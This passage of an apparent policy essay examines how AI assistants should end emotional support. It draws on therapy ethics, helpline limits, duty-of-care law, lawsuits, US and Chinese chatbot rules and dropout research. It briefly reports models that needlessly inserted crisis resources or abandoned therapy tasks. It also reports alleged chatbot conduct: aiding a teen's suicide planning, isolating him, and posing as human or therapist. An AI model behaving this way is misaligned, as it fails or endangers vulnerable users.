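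An assistant that followed a therapist's rules on competence might also send people away needlessly. Suhas BN and colleagues found that safety-trained models inserted crisis resources into controlled therapy exercises and sometimes abandoned the task. In exercises where a patient learns to challenge a distorted thought, one model's task completeness fell from 92% to 71% when the researchers made the scenarios more severe. An assistant this cautious might give Ruth a crisis number when she says she misses her husband.

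Both objections are good reasons not to borrow the therapist's role and vocabulary. They are much weaker as arguments against giving reasons, warning people of changes and mentioning other help, because an assistant can do all three without posing as a clinician.

### The trusted friend

People do not discharge a friend who has recovered. Many friendships fade without anyone deciding to end them, but a friend who disappears after months of nightly personal conversations has behaved badly, and people can recognize this without a professional code. On this model, the assistant would remain available after Ruth felt better, be honest with her about anything it could not discuss, and, as a good friend would, encourage her to see other people.

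The comparison fails because friendship is mutual and doesn't require a paid subscription. A friend sometimes needs Ruth's help, and being needed may do her good. One participant in Vecchione and colleagues' study called Claude a "pseudo friend", and another wished there were a person to talk to instead.

### The teacher

Kelly and colleagues recommend an approach they call "scaffold then fade". The system gives a lot of structured support at first and gradually hands responsibility to the user, much as a driving instructor prepares a pupil to drive without her. They also recommend discussing this plan with users at the outset and letting them adjust the pace.

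This could work well for a skill, such as managing panic or preparing for a difficult conversation. The assistant might help Ruth practise telling her sister about the quarrel, then leave her to do it herself. But grief is not a skill, and Ruth did not ask for training. If the assistant gradually withdrew without her agreement, she would only notice that it had become less helpful. Kelly and colleagues say the benefits of planning for the end in this way are not yet established.

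### The telephone helpline

A helpline resembles an assistant more closely than a friend or teacher does. It is often open all night, its callers are usually anonymous, and it has no treatment plan for them. Helplines have also struggled with repeat callers for over 50 years.

Pirkis, Middleton and colleagues (2016), in *Frequent callers to telephone helplines*, analysed 411,725 calls to Lifeline, Australia's largest helpline. Frequent callers, roughly those who rang 20 or more times a month, were 3% of callers and made 60% of the calls. The researchers also surveyed 69 frequent callers. Of these, 59% said they had nobody else to talk to and 39% said they were in an immediate crisis. Pirkis and colleagues rejected the idea that these people were time-wasters, but thought anonymity and unlimited access encouraged them to keep calling. They proposed giving each frequent caller a named worker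 and set times for calls, perhaps tapering from daily to monthly.

Some helplines set fixed limits. The British charity Samaritans restricts anyone who makes 100 calls or talks for 20 hours within 30 days, according to its *Why have I been restricted from calling?* The caller hears a recorded message asking them to contact a support team, which may agree a plan for further calls. Otherwise the restriction lasts 30 days. Under a separate rule, Samaritans blocks threatening or sexually abusive callers for 90 days, then for 12 months if the abuse continues.

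In *The Samaritans*, the journalist Ruth Hunt describes how Helen Timson, a disabled campaigner who was grieving for her mother, rang in a crisis and heard the recording. The charity offered her calls at agreed times, but she declined because her needs were unpredictable. She said she felt she had been "put on the naughty step" and would never ring again. Samaritans told her that frequent calling may increase dependency. Hunt's main complaint is that callers can't easily find out about the limits before they reach them.

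The US crisis line, 988, does not allow its centres to block anyone. Under 988 Lifeline's *Guidance for Supporting Familiar Individuals* (2020, updated 2024), supervisors may limit the length or frequency of contact, but the limits should benefit the caller as well as the centre. Staff should explain the reason for the limits and, where possible, agree them with the caller. Centres have sometimes been harsher in practice. Cahan (2023), in *How suicide prevention hotlines struggle with repeat callers*, reported that a Wisconsin centre was limiting some people to 20 minutes a call and others to three calls in a given period, because it could not keep up with demand. The psychiatrist Mark Olfson told Cahan he knew of no evidence that restricting crisis services leads to good outcomes.

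Research has mostly measured whether people call less. In *Repeat Callers and the Samaritan Telephone Crisis Line*, Hall and Schlosar found that five months after a Samaritans branch in southern Alberta began restricting repeat callers, the time spent on them had fallen from 172.2 hours to 82.3. This shows that restrictions save time, but not that they help callers. In *Systematic Review of Research and Interventions With Frequent Callers*, Mishara, Côté and Dargis examined 27 studies and collected ten recommendations, ranging from severe limits to regular calls made by the helpline. They found little data on whether any of these helps callers. They also note that critics regard stopping the calls as abandonment, and that many frequent callers already use other services that do not meet their needs.

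Unlimited calling has not been a clear success either. Mishara and Côté (2024), in *How to Help Frequent Callers to Suicide Prevention Helplines*, assessed 318 calls from 24 frequent callers to the US line. Three callers improved markedly, while 63% showed no noticeable change. The way counsellors handled the calls may partly explain this, since in another sample they expressed no empathy in 47% of calls.

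Lifeline Australia's *Frequent Help Seeker Project Alpha Closure Report & Recommendations* (2025) describes a gentler approach in which trained staff rang frequent callers outside moments of crisis. The calls participants made themselves fell from 65 to 30 a month. The report gives no comparison group, and some of this drop might have happened anyway. Mishara and Côté found that 45% of one month's frequent callers fell below the threshold for frequent calling the next month, though sometimes because a centre had limited their calls. Lifeline concluded that it helps these callers by listening, rather than by trying to fix their problems or refer them elsewhere. LifeLine International's *Frequent Caller Management* (2026) rejects punitive denial of service and discretionary limits as potentially harmful, and recommends talking openly with people about how often they call.

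Shout, a British text line, has studied endings closer to a chatbot's. Its users often complained that volunteers had closed the conversation abruptly. Mental Health Innovations' *Abrupt conversation endings* reports that volunteers in these cases often mentioned the time limit only shortly before closing, and that some shared links to get out of a difficult conversation. Shout now asks volunteers to explain the limit at the start, and has trained them to let texters choose what support they get. An assistant that answers a painful message with only a telephone number is doing much the same as the volunteers who shared links to get out of a conversation.

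Helplines limit calls mainly because a frequent caller can keep a suicidal person waiting. That reason doesn't apply to an AI assistant. A company can still cite dependency to justify limiting distressed users, as Samaritans does, but the helpline studies provide little evidence that limits cure it. The studies better support telling people about any limit before they reach it.

### Which duties carry over

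The table applies these comparisons to the clinical duties. When a duty changes form, it often becomes the company's responsibility, whereas in therapy it belongs to the therapist in the conversation.

| Clinical duty | For an AI assistant | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Explain limits and likely endings at the outset | Changed form | Support often begins unnoticed, so the explanation should come when the conversation turns personal. |
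| End treatment the client no longer needs | Lapses | There is no course to complete, and continued access takes nobody else's place. |
| End treatment that is not helping | Changed form | The assistant can say so and suggest something else, without cutting the user off. |
| Stop doing harm | Carries over | Harm does not depend on a licence. Often the assistant can stop the harmful pattern and keep talking. |
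| Give reasonable notice | Changed form | A user can follow a refusal with a new chat, but cannot undo a shutdown or a change of model. |
| Explain the reason for an ending | Carries over | Users, like clients, may otherwise blame themselves. |
| Review progress before the end | Changed form | Without agreed goals, the most the assistant can offer is a summary, if the user wants one. |
| Suggest other providers | Changed form | A referral helps only if the other help suits the problem and the user can reach it. |
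| Help transfer care and records | Changed form | The assistant usually has no colleague to contact, but the company can let users export their conversations. |
| Arrange cover for interruptions | Changed form | Software takes no holidays, but services fail, and users need to know where else to turn. |
| Secure urgent help in a crisis | Changed form | The assistant may not know who or where the user is, so it should give emergency contacts and stay in the conversation. |
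| Follow up a client who drops out | Lapses | Leaving is the user's choice, and a message from the company could be a sales tactic. |
| Keep self-interest out of the decision | Carries over | Companies can profit from prolonging support and protect themselves by cutting it short. |

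## Whether an AI assistant or its maker owes users a duty of care

A duty of care is a legal or moral obligation to take reasonable care not to harm a particular person. In an American negligence case, the claimant must establish this duty before a court will ask whether the defendant was careless and whether the carelessness caused the harm. A company might also owe a user a moral duty that no court would enforce. Therapists accept the duties in their professional codes when they enter the profession. AI companies have made no such commitment, so holding them to similar duties requires another basis.

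### Taking charge of someone and then stopping

American tort law imposes no general duty to rescue. A driver who sees a stranger lying unconscious in the snow may legally drive on. But if she puts him in her car and then leaves him on a deserted road, she may be liable for what happens to him.

Under section 324 of the American Law Institute's Restatement (Second) of Torts (1965), an influential summary of the law, someone who takes charge of a helpless person must take reasonable care of them. A rescuer who stops helping is liable for the resulting bodily harm if stopping leaves the person worse off than when the rescuer took charge. Section 323 is broader and covers anyone who undertakes services they should recognise as necessary to protect another person. They are liable for physical harm caused by their carelessness if it increased the risk or the other person relied on their help.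 The Restatement (Third) keeps both rules in substance, in sections 42 and 44, and adds that a rescuer must take reasonable care before stopping if the person is in imminent danger of serious physical harm.

Applied to AI, the argument is that a company offers an assistant knowing that some distressed people will turn to it. A suicidal user might write to it one night, get a sympathetic reply, and therefore not ring a friend. If the assistant closes the conversation two hours later, when the friend is asleep, the user would be worse off than if it had never replied.

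The weakest step is the claim that the company has taken charge of someone helpless. A person who can type can usually dial a number, and Ruth is not helpless. Section 323 fits better because it does not require helplessness. According to a comment on that section, volunteers can normally stop helping at any time unless they have increased the danger or the other person has passed up other help in reliance on them. A claimant would have to prove that she passed up other help. Both sections also concern physical harm, so they might cover a suicide attempt after an abrupt refusal, but not Ruth's sadness at losing a listener.

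### Dependence on the company's choices

The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985) that people have special responsibilities towards those whose interests depend on their actions and choices. He thought this vulnerability explained special responsibilities better than the promises or contracts to which many philosophers trace them, since nobody agrees to become the child of parents who will one day need care. On his account, the responsibility grows with the other person's dependence.

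On this argument, the company would owe Ruth some protection, even if it had promised her nothing, because it could take away the only listener she has confided in with a single update. How much protection it owes would depend on how much she stands to lose.

If dependence alone created a duty of care, people would seem to owe too many duties. A man who falls in love with a colleague may be devastated when she turns him down, but she does not owe him a relationship, or even a gradual withdrawal. One could reply that an AI company, unlike the colleague, built the product the user is attached to, earns money from it, and can predict that some users will become attached. This is a good reply, but much of the argument then rests on the company's conduct rather than the user's vulnerability, which mainly determines how much care the company should take.

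Goodin also wanted to reduce dependence that the stronger party can exploit, especially when someone can get something they need from only one source. For Ruth, this would mean helping her find other people to talk to, as well as not withdrawing suddenly.

Chinese regulators have gone further in this direction than American ones. Xin (辛, 2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, compares a draft of China's rules on AI companions with laws in New York and California. Xin concludes that the American laws let users decide how far the relationship goes and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide, while the Chinese approach treats users as vulnerable in that relationship. The final Chinese rules give special protection to minors and the elderly. Dong and Wang (董, 汪, 2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise these rules for using a single criterion to identify vulnerable groups, and want regulators to consider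 mental state too. At 61, Ruth would count as elderly under Chinese law, but her dependence on the assistant has more to do with her bereavement than her age.

### "I'm always here"

A company may also owe a duty because it encouraged people to rely on it. The companion app Replika has advertised itself as "always here to listen and talk", and a model may write something similar without being told to. In the lawsuit *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide allege that ChatGPT wrote to him, "Still listening. Still your friend."

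The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave a moral account of such cases in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Suppose someone intentionally or carelessly leads another person to expect something, and has good reason to believe that the person will suffer a significant loss if it does not happen. Scanlon argues that they must take reasonable steps to prevent the loss, and that an early warning may be enough, whereas someone who makes a promise must ordinarily keep it. If "I'm always here" only creates an expectation, the company can meet its duty by telling Ruth in good time that the service will close.

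A reasonable user probably would not take the sentence literally, since people say it to friends without committing themselves to be available indefinitely. The company could also object that it never wrote or approved the words. Air Canada made a similar argument after its website chatbot misinformed a grieving customer about bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but in 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay the customer.

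The argument that inviting reliance creates a duty of care is therefore strongest against companion apps marketed as always being there for the user. It is weaker against a general-purpose assistant whose maker says openly that the product wasn't designed for emotional support, unless the assistant's replies repeatedly contradict that.

### Fiduciary duty

A fiduciary, such as a lawyer or trustee, must put another person's interests ahead of their own when acting for that person. The legal scholar Jack Balkin argued in 2016 that some online companies are "information fiduciaries", because people entrust them with sensitive information and cannot check what they do with it. Such companies would owe users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. An assistant that stores the details of a user's marriage fits this description at least as well as a social network does.

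Loyalty is the hardest part to justify. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that a company's directors already owe duties to its stockholders, whose interests can conflict with users' interests. If a more distant manner from the assistant would be better for Ruth but would lead her to cancel her subscription, the directors could not easily serve both her and the stockholders. Legislators could still impose a narrower duty, such as a ban on keeping her subscribed by using what she has confided.

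Even a true fiduciary may end the relationship. A lawyer can usually withdraw from a case after giving the client notice and handing over the papers, and a trustee can resign.

### Who owes the duty, and what it requires

The company would owe the duty of care, because it decides how the model behaves and when to withdraw the model, and it can pay damages. A model has no money and no legal standing. How the model words a refusal matters, but the wording is part of how the company meets its obligations, much as the layout of a shop's stairs is part of how the shop meets its own.

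Responsibility is harder to assign when one company builds a companion app on another company's model. The app maker chooses the character's personality and deals with the users, but the model's developer decides when to retire the model. An app maker that gets two weeks' notice cannot give its users two months. For similar reasons, Dong and Wang want China to separate the duties of direct and indirect providers.

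The four arguments support a duty to end support with care, which requires more than a warning if the user is in danger at that moment. None of them implies that a company must provide support forever or answer every request. A user who asks for a method of suicide, for example, has no claim to an answer.

### Objections

Companies usually state in their terms that the service may change or stop and does not replace professional care. A clear warning at the right time weakens a claim based on reliance, but it does much less against the other arguments. A warning from the driver would not have made the stranger on the deserted road any safer. Illinois has already limited the effect of such terms in a related setting. Under its *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* (Illinois General Assembly), accepting broad terms of use does not count as a client's consent to a therapist's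 use of AI on recorded sessions.

Another objection is that adults may choose unwise friendships, so perhaps they should be equally free to choose an AI companion without a company or court protecting them from it. According to AEI's *Free speech or culpable conduct*, Character Technologies, the maker of the companion app Character.AI, made a similar legal argument that a ruling against it would violate users' right to receive speech. This objection has some force against compulsory time limits, at least for adults, but almost none against notice of a shutdown, which gives Ruth time to save her conversations and decide what to do next.

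Companies usually have no professional relationship with users, and can cite this in their defence, but negligence law doesn't require one. Motorists, for example, owe a duty of care to pedestrians they have never met. The professional relationship matters mainly for positive duties such as referring a client or arranging cover. Some claimants now dispute companies' claim to have no such relationship. The parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence when it designed a schedule for reducing her medication, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

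The most serious objection is that liability could make companies refuse emotional support more often. If a company can lose a lawsuit over a supportive conversation that went wrong, but not over a refusal, its lawyers will prefer the refusal. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, raises the possibility that such lawsuits will "overrun and extinguish the AI industry". Trade associations made milder complaints about California's Senate Bill 1119, a chatbot safety law for minors. According to a California Assembly analysis of the bill, a coalition led by the state's Chamber of Commerce objected to burdensome compliance obligations, and a group representing startups objected to disproportionate costs. OpenAI supported the law, but it is large enough to absorb costs that might put a startup out of business.

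A duty of care that also covered how an assistant ends or declines a conversation would reduce companies' incentive to refuse too often, because an abrupt refusal would carry legal risk too. Some incentive would probably remain, because harm from a refusal is much harder to prove. A harmful conversation leaves a transcript that can be used in court, but after a refusal the user may log off, leaving little evidence of what a kinder reply would have changed. This is a reason for regulators to check refusals directly instead of leaving them to lawsuits.

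### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

A federal judge in Florida considered whether a chatbot company owes a duty of care in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025). Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. He had talked for months to characters on Character.AI, mainly ones based on *Game of Thrones*, and believed he had fallen in love with one of them. The defendants asked the judge to dismiss the case. At that stage, a judge must assume the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the order of 21 May 2025 decided only whether Garcia's claims could proceed.

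In Florida, someone who normally has no duty to prevent a suicide can assume one by taking custody and control of the person. Garcia conceded that the company never had physical custody of her son and relied instead on its control over the app. The judge found that she had cited no authority for this argument. An earlier Florida ruling had based a hospital's duty to its patients on its ability to supervise and restrain them, which a chatbot company cannot do. This makes it harder to argue in Florida that an assistant takes charge of its users.

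Garcia succeeded on a different ground. Florida law also imposes a duty on anyone whose activity creates a general and foreseeable "zone of risk", if they can control the risk. Garcia alleged that the defendants knew of the dangers when they released Character.AI. The judge held that this was enough for a duty to reduce the risk or make sure others were protected from it.

This duty arises from putting a risky product on the market, whether or not the product ever comforted anyone. It might still apply to endings, because a company that knows sudden withdrawal can harm attached users arguably creates a foreseeable risk whenever it withdraws a companion without warning. Garcia did not make this argument. She sued over the app's design and the conversations, though her complaint quoted a journal entry in which Sewell wrote that he and the character became depressed when they were apart.

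The judge was also "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. She treated Character.AI as a product for Garcia's complaints about defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks, but not for complaints about ideas or expressions within it. By that reasoning, failing to warn users of a shutdown looks like a product defect, while the wording of a refusal looks more like expression. Garcia could also pursue a claim that the company deceived users with characters that insisted they were real people or were labelled as therapists.

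In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle. The order therefore remains one trial court's ruling on the pleadings, and judges elsewhere do not have to follow it.

### *Raine v. OpenAI* and later cases

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court in August 2025, four months after their son Adam died. They alleged that ChatGPT had helped him plan his suicide and had drawn him away from his family. They also complained that it did not end the conversation or start any emergency procedure after he described an attempt. They asked the court to order OpenAI to end conversations about suicide methods automatically.

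On the Raines' view, care sometimes requires an assistant to end the conversation. This conflicts with the case for staying during a crisis, when an assistant can often do little else. An assistant can partly reconcile the two by refusing to discuss suicide methods while continuing to talk to the person. Automatically ending the whole conversation would also cut off someone who mentioned a method while asking for help to stay alive.

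OpenAI denied liability in November 2025, arguing that Adam had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. If that count is right, it is also evidence that repeated referrals may achieve little when nobody checks whether the user has acted on them.

Families have since brought more cases. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes a mother's case alleging that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's death. On 16 October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI in San Francisco, one over the death of a 15-year-old. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI the same month under consumer protection laws, alleging that it had hurt children and deceived adults.

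These are allegations, and the best-known concern what a chatbot told someone or how its maker designed it. Someone harmed because an assistant stopped responding would have to persuade a court to extend the same reasoning to the loss of support.

### State laws in the United States

Legislators have moved faster than the courts, though mostly on matters other than how emotional support ends. The Illinois act allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy, and it bars them from letting an AI system communicate therapeutically with clients, even under their supervision. Therapeutic communication includes emotional support and empathy in response to distress, but only in a clinical or professional setting. The act exempts self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy.

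An assistant that comforts Ruth probably falls outside the act, but a cautious company might not want to risk a fine of up to $10,000 per violation. The act gives companies a reason to cut emotional conversations short in Illinois, but doesn't cover how to end them or where to send the user.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, regulates companion chatbots, meaning systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, so a general-purpose assistant with memory could well be covered. Operators may not let a chatbot engage with users unless they have a protocol for suicidal users that includes referral to a crisis service. They must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break.

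From July 2027, operators also have to report how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year, but the count will not show whether anyone reached help. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A company that complies still has its duties under other laws, so compliance would not automatically defeat a negligence claim like the Raines'. The law has no provision on how users leave the service or on notice before a shutdown.

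*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares twelve states' laws, nine of which take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to disclose that the chatbot is an AI, and to detect suicidal users and refer them to help. Most add protections for minors, and several forbid chatbots from posing as mental health professionals. The common themes it identifies do not include exit or notice of shutdown.

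Some of these laws require companies to do more than give the user a telephone number. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require procedures for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis. Oregon's law is the most demanding because the company must use "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide what further intervention to offer someone who still expresses suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources. Such a rule would have been relevant to Adam Raine's case, if he did receive more than 100 referrals.

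Washington's law addresses reliance by restricting chatbots from asking minors for spending that they present as necessary to maintain the relationship, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. Mondaq's *Washington's new AI companion chatbot law* explains that users can sue under the state's consumer protection law and that a court may increase their damages up to threefold, with a cap of $25,000.

California passed stricter rules for minors in September 2026. Senate Bill 1119, named after Adam Raine, limits how long minors may use chatbots and requires the operator to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Companies that fail to act could be liable, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026). The alert is closer to a warm handoff than a hotline number is, because it brings in someone who knows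 the child. But it might also stop some teenagers from confiding in the chatbot, particularly if their parents are part of the problem. The time limit could also cut off a conversation at a bad moment unless the company plans for that.

On 28 October 2026, New York's governor signed a law that prohibits unsafe chatbot features for minors from 1 January 2027. In *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, LaCasse counts 12 categories of these features, including pretending to be human and encouraging self-harm. The attorney general can sue developers, and Levy reports that the penalties could include shutting down the chatbot and destroying data. A penalty meant to protect teenagers could therefore take away both a companion and the record of their conversations. Courts could reduce this harm by requiring notice before a shutdown, except where the chatbot is too dangerous to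 leave running.

California's proposed Assembly Bill 1988, the PAUSE Act, would require a chatbot to show a warning and refer the user to the 988 crisis line after the user makes a credible statement of intent to harm themselves or others. If the user made another such statement within 72 hours, the chatbot would have to stop replying until a human moderator had reviewed the case, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The bill reached the state Senate in May 2026 (CalMatters, *AB 1988*, 2026).

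According to another analysis of the bill, operators may not describe the pause to the user as a punishment, violation or enforcement action, or give the user a diagnosis. This rule is sensible and would be useful for refusals in general. The pause itself is riskier. A moderator who replies within two minutes gives the user a human judgement that the chatbot could not provide, but if the review takes until morning, the law will have cut the user off from the chatbot during the worst part of the night.

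### China's rules

China's Interim Measures on human-like AI interaction services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, cover services that imitate a person's character and communication style to provide continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) notes that the measures exclude work assistants and question-answering services that do not involve such interaction, and probably do not apply to providers based abroad. It is unclear how regulators would treat a work assistant that someone like Ruth had come to use every night for comfort.

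Unlike the Illinois act and Senate Bill 243, the measures have explicit rules on users leaving and services shutting down. City-Yuwa (シティユーワ法律事務所, 2026) translated the full text into Japanese in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*. Under Article 19, a provider must offer an easy way to exit, stop promptly when the user asks to leave, and not obstruct them by continuing the conversation. Article 20 requires a provider to give advance notice when it stops offering the service or, if that is impossible, to publish an announcement promptly. The draft, summarised in Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, already contained both ideas.

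The crisis rules go further than California's. Providers must collect details such as the user's age and an emergency contact at registration. If a user shows extreme emotion, the service must respond with calming content and encourage the user to seek help. When a user is clearly in a life-threatening state, the provider must intervene and promptly get in touch with the guardian or emergency contact. The December 2025 draft also required a human to take over the conversation in suicide cases, but the final text doesn't specify the form of intervention. Someone who fears their family's reaction might give a false contact or say less, so the rule could reduce the disclosures that the provider depends on.

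Article 24 requires a provider that discovers a major safety risk to take measures such as restricting functions or suspending the service. These measures could conflict with the duty to give notice, although Article 20 allows for cases where advance notice is impossible. Article 16 lets users copy their chat records, so they could keep their conversations if they learned of a shutdown in time.

The notice rule sets no minimum period and does not require the provider to give a reason or suggest another source of support. The fines are small for a large company, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) even when a violation endangers life or health and causes harm. Article 10 requires providers to define safety requirements for upgrades and for ending a service, but not to tell users about an upgrade. A company that kept the app running could therefore replace the model behind a companion without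 warning and not clearly break the notice rule.

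## What happens to people who drop out of support or lose it

Rules on notice and referral depend on somebody knowing when the support is about to end. Many people leave therapy without telling anyone beforehand, and an app user can leave by not opening the app again. Others lose support they wanted to keep.

### How many people leave therapy early

In *Premature Discontinuation in Adult Psychotherapy*, Swift and Greenberg (2012) pooled 669 studies published between July 1990 and June 2010, with 83,834 adult clients, and found an average dropout rate of 19.7%. Rates in individual studies ranged from 0% to 74%, so the rate at any particular clinic may be far from the average.

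Dropout rates did not differ significantly between kinds of therapy, but they were higher in studies closer to ordinary practice (26.0%) than in controlled trials (17.0%). Trainees lost 26.6% of their clients, compared with 17.2% for qualified therapists. Dropout was also higher in the treatment of personality disorders (25.6%) than of anxiety disorders (16.2%), and younger clients dropped out more often.

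In an earlier meta-analysis, Wierzbicki and Pekarik (1993) put the dropout rate at 46.9%, more than twice as high. They averaged 125 studies without weighting them, so a study of 20 clients counted as much as one of 900. Some of the studies included children. Swift and Greenberg suspect that researchers at the time often published a dropout rate only when dropout was their subject or had become a noticeable problem.

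Their results support this suspicion. Studies they found by repeating the 1993 search, which used keywords such as "dropout" and "attrition", had an average dropout rate of 28.1%, while studies they found through reviews of treatment outcomes averaged 16.4%. But 28.1% is far below 46.9%, so selective reporting probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Some of the fall may be real, because short treatments with a fixed length became more common. Treatments limited to 20 sessions or fewer had a dropout rate of 17.8%, compared with 29.0% for treatments with no limit. However, clients weren't randomly assigned to these treatments, so the time limit may not be the reason they stayed.

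### How the definition changes the rate

Swift and Greenberg define dropout as a client stopping treatment, without the therapist's agreement, before recovering from the problem they sought help for. This definition is hard to apply because researchers often don't know whether someone who stopped coming had recovered, so they use simpler measures.

Suppose ten people start a twelve-session treatment for depression at an invented clinic:

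- Four attend all twelve sessions.
- One recovers by the eighth session and agrees with the therapist to stop there.
- Two recover by the fifth session and don't turn up for the sixth.
- Two are still depressed when they stop coming after the third session.
- One is still depressed when she stops coming after the ninth.

The therapist correctly judges that the three depressed clients left too early. She also thinks that one of the two clients who recovered by the fifth session left too early, because he never told her he felt better. The table compares the clinic's dropout rate under five definitions with the average Swift and Greenberg found in studies using each definition.

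| Definition of dropout | Invented clinic | Average in Swift and Greenberg's studies |
|---|---|---|
| Did not complete the treatment | 6 of 10 (60%) | 18.4% |
| Attended fewer than a set number of sessions (here, four) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 18.3% |
| Missed an appointment and never returned | 5 of 10 (50%) | 24.4% |
| Left too early in the therapist's judgement | 4 of 10 (40%) | 37.6% |
| Left before recovering | 3 of 10 (30%) | No average given |

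The clinic's dropout rate varies from 20% to 60% depending on the definition, although the ten clients and their treatment stay the same. The averages in the last column come from different studies, so the definition may not explain all of the difference between them. For example, researchers may rely on the therapist's judgement more often in ordinary clinics, where dropout is higher anyway.

No single definition of dropout suits every purpose, and Xiao (2023) argues against settling on one. A manager who wants to know how many appointments are wasted should count missed appointments, but a researcher who wants to know how many people still need help has to measure their symptoms. A dropout rate of "one in five" therefore means little unless the study explains whom it counted as dropouts.

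### Why dropouts tend to do worse

Clients who drop out tend to have worse outcomes and be less satisfied with their treatment than those who stay. Leaving may not be the cause, since clients may leave because the treatment is failing. *Dropout and therapeutic alliance* (Sharf, Primavera and Diener, 2010) combined 11 studies with 1,301 clients and found that those who dropped out had a weaker alliance, meaning a poorer working relationship with the therapist, than those who stayed. The difference was about half a standard deviation. For example, a client who dislikes his psychologist and is still having panic attacks might leave after a month and still be having them a year later, but staying with the same psychologist for those eleven months might not have helped him.

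The way a study defines dropout can also be enough to make dropouts look worse off. If it counts people as dropouts only when they leave before recovering, they will be less well than the clients who completed treatment, regardless of how leaving affected them.

Some people leave because they are better. Defining dropout by the number of sessions attended misclassifies clients who recover quickly, as Swift and Greenberg point out. It also counts clients who attend for months without improving as successes. A study that required twelve sessions would record a client as a dropout if she began to sleep properly after six and cancelled the rest.

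Still, such recoveries probably account for only a minority of early departures. Swift and Greenberg cite a review in which the median client stayed for five or six sessions, and other research suggesting that it takes about 18 sessions for half of clients to recover. Many people who leave early are therefore probably still unwell, even if leaving is not the cause.

### Endings the client did not choose

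When a therapist moves away or a clinic closes, treatment ends regardless of how the client is doing. In principle, this makes the effects of such endings easier to study than the effects of dropout. A researcher could compare clients of a clinic that lost its funding with similar clients of one that stayed open, and any later difference in symptoms would be less likely to come from differences between the clients. This comparison would not work if the therapist ended treatment because it was failing, since those clients were already doing badly.

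Dropout rates don't reliably separate people who leave support from people who lose it. Swift and Greenberg's definition covers only people who decide to leave, so a client whose therapist resigns has not dropped out. But a study that defines dropout by the number of sessions attended might still count her as a dropout if her therapist resigned after the third session.

Kelly and colleagues cite a qualitative counselling study in which clients took the ending worse when the counsellor imposed it. Such a study can describe what clients felt, but it cannot show how common those feelings are or whether the clients' symptoms came back.

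When a therapist leaves a clinic, the clinic can avoid a complete loss of care by transferring clients to a colleague, but clients can still drop out at several points. Suppose a departing therapist has 40 clients and the clinic offers each of them a new therapist. Thirty accept, 24 come to the first appointment, and 18 are still attending two months later. The clinic has lost 22 of the 40, or 55%. A study that began counting at that first appointment would find a loss of only 6 out of 24, or 25%, because it would leave out the 16 clients who never came.

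Training clinics routinely transfer clients, because trainees leave when their placements end. University-based clinics, which include many training clinics, had the highest dropout rate of any setting in Swift and Greenberg's analysis, at 30.4%. Transfers might contribute to this, but so might the trainees' inexperience and the youth of many clients at student counselling centres. The analysis did not separate these causes, so the figure can't be used to estimate how many clients drop out when they are transferred.

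When a whole clinic closes, it is harder on clients than a transfer because the colleagues who could have taken over are gone too. A client may have to join another clinic's waiting list and explain everything again to a stranger. The closest equivalent for Ruth would be if her assistant were shut down, because she would lose both the assistant she talks to and its stored notes about her husband.

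### Dropout in trials of apps and chatbots

People drop out of mental health chatbot trials at about the same rate as they drop out of psychotherapy. Jabir, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Attrition in Conversational Agent–Delivered Mental Health Interventions*, combined 41 randomised trials and found that 21.8% of the people who received a chatbot dropped out. The rate was 18.1% in trials of up to eight weeks and 26.6% in longer ones. In the longer trials, people with the chatbot were more likely to drop out than people in the comparison groups. In the shorter ones, the difference could have been due to chance.

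Jabir and colleagues counted someone as a dropout if they didn't complete the assessment at the end of the trial, so these figures don't measure how many people stopped using the chatbot. They would include a participant who talked to the chatbot every day but ignored the final questionnaire, and leave out one who abandoned the chatbot on the second day but filled in the questionnaire to collect a payment.

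The search for trials ended in June 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, so the results mostly concern older chatbots that follow scripts. People might stay longer with a system that can discuss anything. Dropout was higher in trials where the chatbot worked without human support and in trials where it had no symptom tracking, but these trials may have differed from the others in other ways too.

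Trials of mental health apps in general give similar results. *Identifying what works in mental health apps through meta-regression analyses*, which covers 169 trials and 41,807 people, found that dropout after about six weeks averaged 28.0% in the groups that received an app and 23.7% in the comparison groups. *Effectiveness of digital interventions for eight mental disorders*, a synthesis of 168 trials of digital treatments, found that dropout was mostly below about 20% but was often higher among people who received the treatment.

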